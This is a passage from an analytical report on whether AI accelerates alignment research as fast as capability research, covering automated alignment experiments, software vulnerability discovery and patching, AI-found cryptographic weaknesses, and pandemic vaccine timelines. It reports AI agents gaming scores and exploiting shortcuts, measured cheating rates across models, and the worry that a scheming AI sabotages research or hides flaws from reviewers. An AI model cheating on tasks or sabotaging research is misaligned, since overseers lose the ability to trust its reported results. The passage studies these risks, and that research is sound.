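Bowman does not describe finished safeguards for the final period. He writes that if adequate ones exist by then, it will probably be only because AI greatly accelerated safety research during the middle period. He warns that the middle period could end abruptly if AI research starts to accelerate itself. In 2024, he wrote that Anthropic's policy was to pause if it could not demonstrably control the risks. Without a pause, his plan works only if Carlsmith's "sweet spot" exists and lasts long enough for the safety research.

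## Whether AI speeds up safety research as much as AI development

Bowman's plan defers developing the safeguards for superhuman systems until a takeoff in which AI does much of the inventing. His plan, Carlsmith's safety loop and Cotton-Barratt's safety tax all depend on how much AI speeds up safety research compared with the research that makes AI more capable. This comparison probably matters more than any other for the tools that keep AI systems themselves under control.

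A laboratory can make up for a small difference by moving people and chips to safety work. But if AI sped up capability research 100 times as much as safety research, a laboratory that used to spend 9 percent of its effort on safety would have to spend 91 percent to keep the two advancing in the same proportion, and few companies with rivals would do that.

### How much of AI development AI now does

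*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments. Its eight new research tasks include selecting training data and defending a model against adversarial prompts. The model being tested describes an experiment, a coding agent runs it on one Nvidia H100 chip, and the model reads the report and decides what to try next. It can use 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours in all. The coding agent is always the same, so a model gains nothing from being a better programmer. For comparison, 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were given the same budgets and coding agent. At least two of them attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

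compute multiplier = chip time the best expert needed / chip time the model needs for the same result

A model's multiplier is 2 if it needs 10 hours where the expert needed 20. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The estimate is imprecise because there were only eight tasks, and its 95 percent confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, so recent models have mainly become quicker at reaching expert-level results.

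Putting the faster trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model moves its median forecast for the arrival of superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive substitution, and they chose tasks for their quick feedback and easily checked results.

Laboratories' accounts of their own work are less dramatic. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Even if the estimate is right, the overall speedup could be modest. If people used to spend 26 percent of their time on that work and it now took them no time, the laboratory would move 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)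 reports that in August the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

Google was more cautious still. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found that AI now does some parts of AI research and development, with people still involved, but has not significantly accelerated the work end to end. According to an October article in Decrypt, about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

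On 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that AI systems helping to improve their successors had been a major factor in the quality and rapid release of the Gemini 4 models (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). He did not claim that the process runs by itself. The two statements are compatible if AI is now doing work that would otherwise have required more people or chips. The pace he was explaining, four releases in five weeks, is also better evidence of a release schedule than of how fast research is moving.

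### The jump in pretraining loss

The most striking sign of acceleration is in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

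AI-led research could explain such a jump, but so could ordinary catching up. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research at once, using computing power that was already available. gw does not insist that this is true, but considers it the default explanation. The objection is a good one because catching up would produce the same upturn in the trend and then stop. Another year of data should help to distinguish the two explanations.

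In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), has since published his company's curve in response to a proposal that laboratories use loss to pace themselves. He notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns to write code, solve science problems, and be honest and harmless. Loss could therefore fall seven times faster without anyone getting better at alignment.

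Other measures of capability also have problems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. One common measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a person. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates of this length with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks models could handle at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. AI can evidently beat experts at a well-defined research task well before it speeds up a whole laboratory much.

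### What automated alignment researchers have achieved

The matching experiments on safety date mostly from 2026. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave teams of Claude agents a problem that resembles humans supervising an AI cleverer than themselves. A small, weak model judges which of two chat replies is better and makes many mistakes. The agents have to train a stronger model using only those judgements, without the right answers. The score is the share of the possible improvement that they recover:

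gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of a student trained on the right answers − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and a student trained on the right answers is right 80 percent of the time, then a student taught by the teacher that reaches 75 percent has recovered 0.75 of the gap between the two. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents working in parallel recovered 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

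The agents had the advantage of being able to submit answers for scoring an unlimited number of times, which let them fit their methods to the test. They also found shortcuts that the researchers had not predicted. On mathematics problems, for example, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could score well without using the weak teacher.

The agents' methods did not always work elsewhere. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding, but another worked on mathematics and not on coding. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, and it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that they did not draw out the model's judgements properly, but they also conclude that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they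 work with.

A larger experiment followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open-weight models. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitor read their code before each run. The score is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the best method covered:

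| Behaviour | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed measure of success | 96% |
| Lying under pressure | 82% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Giving in to disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Violating privacy | 57% |
| Seeking power for no good reason | 41% |
| Making claims that a source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Agreeing with whatever the user believes | 26% |

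For all ten, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed an average of 85 percent of the gap on lying, while the human ideas closed 20 percent. That exaggerates the difference, because it compares the best method from each run with an average human idea. The agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human one. The humans also could not see their scores and try again, while the agents made about 150 attempts at each problem,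 and the highest of 150 noisy scores tends to be partly luck.

The fixes may weaken the model's general abilities. Agents had to discard any method that clearly did so, but the check used so few questions that it could miss a drop of about ten points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but a drop in all ten cases suggests a real decline.

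Finally, Chen and colleagues asked a weaker model to align a slightly stronger one, as a working safety loop would require. Claude Sonnet 5 got 60 hours to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet's version closed 65 percent of the gap, and the version Anthropic released closed 72 percent. This is the best evidence so far that the loop can work for at least one step. But the two models were only two points apart on a general capability index, and the score covered only the ten behaviours Sonnet was trying to fix. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

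### Is capability research easier to score?

Cotton-Barratt suspected that AI would take over capability research before safety research because capability results are easier to score. These experiments allow a rough check, and AI seems to do about equally well at both kinds of research when results can be scored. It outdid experts at choosing experiments in AI development at about a thirtieth of their cost, and at fixing known alignment failures for about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the humans.

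AI does worse on tasks that can't be scored automatically. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. The estimate for a human expert is 77 percent, even though the researchers first discussed their disagreements and the benchmark keeps only judgements they felt strongly about.

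AI development has the same weakness. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 research proposals by AI models with what researchers in the same fields went on to publish. The models matched the researchers in broad direction but fell far behind in concrete approaches, though a brilliant idea that nobody else had would also have scored badly. There are signs of progress here too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human at difficult points in real research. Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026.

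How much AI speeds up research therefore seems to depend on whether the work can be scored. Both safety research and AI development include some work that can't be, but safety research probably includes more. A developer with a strange idea for making models more capable can train one and see whether it gets better. The corresponding safety test would be to build a system able to take over and see whether it does, which would risk an actual takeover. Chen and colleagues also expect some failures to appear only after an agent has been working for days, which makes each experiment slow. They warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

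How much this matters depends on how much human work is left. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI makes scored work ten times as fast and does nothing for the rest. Scored work is 80 percent of capability research but only 40 percent of safety research. Then

capability speed-up = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6

safety speed-up = 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/10) ≈ 1.6

The laboratory that used to spend 9 percent of its effort on safety would now have to spend 19 percent, which is manageable. Even if AI did the scored work instantly, capability research would run only 5 times as fast and safety research 1.7 times. Keeping up would become much harder if AI then learned to do almost all the remaining capability research. If only 2 percent of the work were left for people, capability research would run 50 times as fast, and the laboratory would need to put 75 percent of its effort into safety. If people are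 still slowing down Google's AI research, as its October report suggests, they are also helping safety research keep up.

### Reasons not to rely on it

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith worries mainly that people might be unable to tell good alignment research from bad. They could judge the work itself, perhaps with help from other AI systems, or study the system that produced it to learn whether its good behaviour on tasks they can check carries over to other tasks. He sees limits to both. He doubts, for instance, that AI help would let the average online gig worker judge new research in string theory. The problem gets worse if an AI system is scheming, or pretending to cooperate while pursuing its own aims, because it may then do bad work on purpose. There may also be too little time or computing power.

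His main reply is that people can start with experimental research. Automated researchers could do a huge amount of work on evaluation methods, including methods for detecting schemers, and people could then use the improved methods to judge harder work. Critics say that alignment depends on conceptual work, which AI companies have less reason to automate. He answers that ordinary science needs conceptual thinking too, so the market will reward AI that is good at it. He thinks much of alignment research is more like biology or physics, where people have a decent record of judging results, than like philosophy or forecasting. The August experiment supports the first step of this plan, automating experimental research, but not the second, judging harder work, because its agents never had to judge anything without a score.

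Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are less hopeful. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that the plan could fail even if no AI system is scheming. Alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks, where there is no clear standard of success and human judgement errs systematically. Training an AI on human approval would leave it with mainly the mistakes that reviewers don't catch. Its mistakes may also differ from human ones, and its arguments may be too hard for people to follow. Copies of a model are also likely to make the same mistakes.

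To illustrate the first of these effects, suppose one result in ten has a serious flaw and reviewers catch 80 percent of flaws. They reject 8 percent of the results, and about 2 percent of those they accept are flawed. If training leaves mostly flaws of the kind they miss, so that they catch only 20 percent, they reject only 2 percent of the results, and about 8 percent of those they accept are flawed. The research looks better to the reviewers because they find fewer flaws, even though more of the work they accept is flawed.

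Jan Leike, one of the researchers behind the April experiment, thinks people can avoid the hardest version of this problem. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that humans only have to build a system that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they trust to do it well, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. They should be able to understand the system's work, since it is in their own field. The system could then solve the rest of the problem if humans could have done so.

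That is a much smaller task, and the experiments suggest it may be achievable. But "as good as they are" assumes that a system reaches human level at everything involved at about the same time. In 2026, models have beaten experts at finding methods that score well but lagged behind them at judging which research is worth doing. A laboratory could easily come to trust a system because it finds such methods, and then rely on it to judge which research to do.

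### Safeguards that exist but are missing from some models

Better safety research helps only if developers use it, and they currently vary widely in how much they do. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

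At least one developer evidently knows how to build a capable model that rarely cheats in these scenarios, so improving the worst results probably doesn't require a new invention. Secrecy may partly explain why other models cheat more, since a rival can't use an OpenAI method it has never seen. It can't explain everything, because two of these models come from the same company and one cheated almost eight times as often as the other. Flash is a lighter model from an earlier generation, and its developers may have spent less on its training, or the available methods may work less well on smaller models.

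Cheating rates also vary with the task. Jaffe and Sherburn's auditor found no cheating in the official results of the leading models they tested, including Claude Fable 5.1. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of those agents had run the same model again, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection.

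Even an agent that rarely cheats produces many false results when it does research in bulk. If it cheats 0.8 percent of the time, 10,000 runs will include about 80 false results, and somebody has to pick them out from the other 9,920. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

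## Software security in 2026: finding flaws and repairing them

Software is the clearest case in which people can watch a danger and its remedy develop together. Attackers look for mistakes in a program that let an outsider do something the programmers never intended, and defenders need to find the same mistakes to remove them. An AI model that is good at finding such flaws is therefore useful to both. Public databases record many of the dates that show which side acted first.

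### From discovery to installation

Finding a flaw protects nobody by itself. Somebody has to confirm that it is real and report it to the program's maintainers, the people who look after its code. The maintainers have to write a patch and release it, and then everyone who runs the program has to install it. An attacker can act at any point until that last step:

| Step | What an attacker can do until defenders complete it |
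|---|---|
| Discovery | Find the flaw first and use it while the maintainers know nothing |
| Checking and reporting | Find the flaw independently, or steal the report |
| Writing and releasing a patch | The same, with more people now in on the secret |
| Installation | Study the patch to learn where the flaw is, then attack anyone who has not installed it |

Releasing a patch helps attackers as well as users, because anyone can compare the new version with the old one and see what changed. Google's threat researchers think attackers may now find it easier to have AI analyse published patches than to have it look for unknown flaws (Greig, 2026, *Google*). They also describe a flaw in BeyondTrust software that another firm's AI agent found on its own. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

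AI can help attackers at the first step too. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker using a previously unknown flaw, with attack code that Google believes AI helped develop. This is the first such case Google has identified. The attacker planned to use the code widely, but Google found it and may have prevented the attack.

### A test with planted flaws

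Nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, so nobody can say what share of them an AI system finds. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, avoided this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge by planting the flaws itself. In the August 2025 final, AI systems from seven teams searched 54 million lines of real software without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), up from 37 percent found and 25 percent patched at the semifinal a year earlier.

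The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Each successful task, such as proving that a flaw existed or fixing it, cost about $152. The cost per repaired flaw was higher, partly because seven teams were searching the same code. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending on computing and language models at $359,000, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that the systems patched. Companies sometimes pay outsiders more than that just to report a flaw.

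In this test, repair almost kept pace with discovery, since the systems patched four out of every five planted flaws they found. They did less well on 18 flaws that nobody had planted, producing 11 patches, all for Java programs and none for C programs.

The competition also ended once a system had submitted its patch, so it didn't test whether maintainers would find time to review the patches or hospitals would install them. DARPA afterwards offered each finalist up to $200,000 for using its system on important open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws this way, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

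### Twice as many flaws

A publicly disclosed flaw usually gets a number in a shared catalogue called CVE. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025, according to *100.000 CVEs* (2026) from the German technology site KIberblick. In September, experts had projected 96,000 by the end of December. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

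Some of this growth comes from how people count. More organisations may now issue CVE numbers, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard. The flaws also differ greatly in importance. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, argues that defenders learn little from the number of fixes in an update, because attackers can use some bugs much more easily than others.

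Attackers do in fact exploit few of them. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4 percent and says it has stayed stable. But a constant share of a doubled total means about twice as many exploited flaws:

2025: 48,150 × 1.4% ≈ 670

2026 to mid-November: 100,222 × 1.4% ≈ 1,400

VulnCheck's own list for 2026 had 1,363 entries by then. Zero Day Clock advises against dividing the number of exploited flaws by the CVE total, because the CVE total depends on who is allowed to issue CVE numbers and the exploited count does not. The number of exploited flaws is therefore a better guide than the share. Google uses a much narrower count and also finds an increase, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 (about 11 a month) to 141 in the first eight months of 2026 (about 18 a month).

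Attacks are also starting sooner. According to VulnCheck, the median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The delay can be far shorter once somebody publishes working attack code. Cerrudo (2026), in *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*, reports that among exploited flaws with public attack code, attackers attacked 91 percent within 48 hours.

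As of July, attackers had exploited only about 1 percent of the flaws found by AI. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was so far helping research more than exploitation. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic and knew of attacks on two of them, compared with about six expected at the general rate of 1.4 percent. The difference could be chance, however, and many of these flaws had not been public for long.

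### Anthropic's backlog

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source groups access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update from May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic wrote that progress was now limited by how quickly people could check, report and patch flaws, rather than by the speed of finding them.

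Outsiders can see this best in open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which stood as follows on 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
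| Patched | 629 |

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, took a lower figure from the ledger in which Anthropic lists individual findings. As Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports, he counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that maintainers had received but not fixed. The two counts give different repaired shares:

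ledger: 217 / (217 + 4,866) ≈ 4.3%

dashboard: 629 / 5,087 ≈ 12.4%

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the dashboard with the ledger. The dashboard includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, but only 217 of those flaws are labeled "fixed" in the ledger. The site also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its critique with an advertisement for its products.

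The choice of count matters even more for the trend. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results a "staggering failure" and notes that between September and November, Anthropic's total rose by nearly 12,000 findings while the number marked as fixed in the ledger rose by only 15. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 421 patched flaws on the dashboard in September, so by that measure repairs had continued, and maintainers had patched 208 more flaws by November.

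Maintainers were still repairing flaws far too slowly. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reported the first figures in May, when maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6.1 percent. The share has since doubled, but the number of unrepaired reports has grown from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At roughly 100 patches a month, maintainers would need more than three years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

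The share of reports patched understates the share of real flaws repaired, because some reports are wrong. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without being checked by an outside firm, often because the maintainers had asked for every report. Even if none of those were real, the 629 patches would amount to only about a third of the remaining 1,862. More than half of the reports were also recent, having entered the ledger since early September, and Anthropic was giving maintainers 90 days before it published details.

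The share also leaves out what companies fix in their own products. In three weeks, business customers used another Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws, and Anthropic attributes this largely to their working on their own code. A patched flaw can still do harm where users have not installed the patch, and Anthropic warns that its figure does not show how many have done so.

In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic's ledger partly meets this objection by including a digital fingerprint of each finding, so that when Anthropic eventually publishes the details, anyone can check that nobody has altered them. Until then, outsiders can't judge whether the findings are any good.

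### Why repair is slower than discovery

DARPA's systems needed 45 minutes to write a patch, but a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to fix. Writing the code is evidently a small part of the job. Maintainers, who are often unpaid volunteers, also have to understand the problem, make sure the fix doesn't break anything else and prepare a release. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

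False alarms use up the same people's time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he examined, he rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and left nine undecided. Severity ratings have been unreliable too. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude called 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3 percent high or critical.

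Since late October, curl has taken reports of minor and moderate flaws only in public, where more people can help assess and fix them. Attackers can also read these reports. Stenberg accepted that risk because over 90 percent of the reports in recent years had been rated below "high", and handling them all in private had become too much work.

The unrepaired flaws existed before Claude found them, so a long list of them is not in itself a new danger. The flaws become more dangerous as other people get models that can find them too. Separate searches do seem to turn up the same flaws, since Garrity found 18 that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them. An attacker with a similar model could presumably have found those 18 as well.

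Anthropic has responded by shortening its deadlines. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says that it aims to publish the most serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, starting with reports made in January 2027. Other flaws get 45 days, and those already under attack get seven. A maintainer who needs two weeks for each serious flaw and handles them one at a time can fix six in 90 days but only two in 30. Anthropic allows extensions and promises to pace its reports to what maintainers can handle. Without these provisions, attackers would get details of flaws that maintainers had not had time to fix.

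### Getting patches installed

Installing patches adds another delay, as it did with the worms of the 2000s. Moody's found in October 2026 that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If patching and attack times are both measured from when a flaw becomes public, a patch would have been in place about a month before the median attack in 2025, but about ten days after it in early 2026. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different sets of flaws, but it shows how an unchanged installation time can become too long when attackers speed up.

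Organisations can install some patches much faster. In June the US cybersecurity agency CISA told federal agencies to set patching deadlines based on whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. In the worst case, an agency has three days to install the patch and must also check whether attackers have already broken in.

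Patching quickly is risky because a patch can break the system it is meant to protect. Faisal (2026), in *AI Found 100,000 Software Flaws This Year*, summarises an argument in Wired magazine that pressure to patch quickly was behind six outages in one week of November, including failures at Microsoft and several banks. Officials said that none was a cyberattack. The link to patching is Wired's interpretation, but a hospital might reasonably want to test an update before installing it.

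Small organisations have fewer people to do any of this. An estimated 100,000 medical providers use OpenEMR, a free program for patient records. In November 2026 researchers published more than 100 flaws in it. VulnCheck put vulnerable copies online in seven countries as decoys, and Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that the first attacks came within a day of the first batch of CVE entries. The decoys recorded over 1,000 attacks from only 12 internet addresses. None of the flaws appeared on CISA's list of exploited flaws, so a clinic that used the list to decide what was urgent would have had no warning from it.

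Decoys record what attackers try but can't measure how many real clinics they break into. Still, the small number of addresses suggests that a few attackers can test many clinics, while each clinic has to install its own update. Attackers also don't need new flaws. The flaws that Zero Day Clock shows them trying in the first week of September 2026 include some published in 2017, 2018 and 2019.

### When the flaw is in the cryptography

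AI has also begun to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Patching one program can't repair a weakness in a method that thousands of programs share. They all have to switch to a different method, as is now happening in preparation for quantum computers.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1,024-bit keys within weeks. One lets attackers bypass older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns breaking many such keys at once, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). The remedy is to use longer keys, which US government standards have required for new signatures since the end of 2013, so the discovery mainly endangers people whose equipment still relies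 on the short ones.

Other findings are still secret. In early December *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, did not announce a pause. It said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

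In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser agrees that researchers should disclose such findings carefully. But she opposes slowing the research because, she argues, nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

If she is right, secrecy helps only if people use the extra time to replace the weak method. Suppose replacement takes five years, and others will discover the weakness in two. If the discoverers publish at once, attackers have five years to use it. If they keep it secret and nobody starts replacing the method until others find the weakness, attackers still get five years, only later. If replacement starts immediately while the details stay secret, attackers get three. This is possible in principle, because an agency can tell people to stop using a method without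 explaining how to break it. But users may be slow to spend money on a threat that nobody will describe, and a pause in research would also delay the discovery of weaknesses in the replacement.

### New software and old machines

Since his reply to AI 2027, Vitalik Buterin has become more specific about how he expects defenders to win in software. Inabinet's *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* describes Buterin's case for formal verification, in which a programmer specifies what a program must do and a computer checks a mathematical proof that it always does so. Such proofs used to take experts too long for most software, and Buterin thinks AI can change that. He grants that a proof may rest on a wrong assumption or overlook the hardware, and that AI also makes it easier to produce large amounts of insecure code.

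Google and Anthropic broadly share his long-run expectation. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, written for Google Cloud, deSouza (2026) expects code eventually to be harder to exploit than ever, but calls the transition a "critical window of risk". Both companies sell security tools, so they have a commercial interest in both predictions.

How safe a program ends up depends on how fast its developers remove flaws compared with how fast they add them. If they add the same number each month and fix a constant share of those present, the number of flaws settles at

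flaws remaining = flaws added per month / share fixed per month

If developers add ten flaws to a program each month and fix 5 percent of the total, the number of flaws settles at 10 / 0.05 = 200. If AI helps them fix 25 percent a month but they also write three times as much code of the same quality, it settles at 30 / 0.25 = 120. If they wrote no more code than before, it would settle at 40, a fivefold improvement.

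Buterin's forecast looks sound for programs like Firefox. Firefox has paid developers, who fixed 271 flaws for one release, and it can update itself on most users' computers. The forecast is much weaker for a program whose maintainers have stopped working on it, or a device whose manufacturer no longer issues updates. None of the flaws in these get fixed, and better AI only makes them easier for attackers to find. Formal verification doesn't help the owner of such a device until somebody rewrites its software and finds a way to install it, or replaces the device.

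## Protection against engineered pathogens

Protecting people from an engineered pathogen takes vaccines, filters, masks and tests. Unlike a software update, these can't be sent over the internet, so somebody has to make and deliver them.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that biology favours the attacker. A defence against an engineered pathogen is complicated and slow to develop, so it would lag behind the pathogen. Pathogens also copy themselves, so the damage grows while the defenders are still working. They add that many viruses still have no cure. They conclude that governments should keep AI that can help people make biological weapons away from terrorists, instead of spreading it widely and trusting defenders to benefit as much as attackers.

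Suppose 100 people catch a new disease and the number of infected people doubles every week. After 100 days there are about two million, and after 140 days over 100 million. Vaccine doses don't multiply like that, because a factory has to fill each vial and a nurse has to give each injection. Researchers also have to test the vaccine first, because even a rare side effect would harm many people if billions of healthy people received it. Kurzweil noted that an attacker doesn't have to do this testing.

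### From a genetic sequence to a billion doses

Covid-19 shows how long each step takes when governments are in a hurry and money is plentiful. The Moderna dates below come from the fact-checking site Gigafact, and the dates for Oxford University's vaccine come from *Accelerated and intensified manufacturing of an adenovirus‐vectored vaccine*.

| Milestone | Date | Days after the sequence |
|---|---|---|
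| Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | 10 January 2020 | 0 |
| Moderna finishes designing its vaccine | 13 January 2020 | 3 |
| Moderna completes its first batch for trials | 7 February 2020 | 28 |
| First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 16 March 2020 | 66 |
| First volunteer receives Oxford's vaccine | 23 April 2020 | 104 |
| Britain authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine | 2 December 2020 | 327 |
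| First use of Oxford's vaccine outside a trial | 4 January 2021 | 360 |
| Release of the billionth Oxford dose | 29 July 2021 | 566 |
| Half the world's people have had a first dose | About November 2021 | About 660 |

Some accounts count from 11 January, including *Pandemic preparedness and response*, a survey of experts on faster vaccine development, which puts the first approvals 326 days later.

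Designing Moderna's vaccine took three days, less than one percent of the time to the first authorisation, so an AI system that could design a vaccine instantly would have saved only those three days. Most of the remaining time went on trials. The large final trials couldn't finish until enough volunteers had caught Covid-19 in ordinary life to show whether vaccinated volunteers caught it less often. Better AI might improve vaccine designs so that fewer candidates fail, but it can't speed up the rate at which volunteers are infected.

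Manufacturing could have gone much faster. The Oxford vaccine's developers later improved their production process, and *Accelerated and intensified manufacturing* reports an estimate that, with today's knowledge, a billion doses could have been ready before the end of May 2020. This would have required factories, staff and materials on standby, and a funder willing to pay for doses that might fail in trials. Early doses would have helped only if the trials had gone equally fast.

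Delivery of COVID-19 vaccines was slowest in the poorest countries. At the end of 2021, almost two years after the virus's genetic sequence was published, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose.

### The 100-day goal

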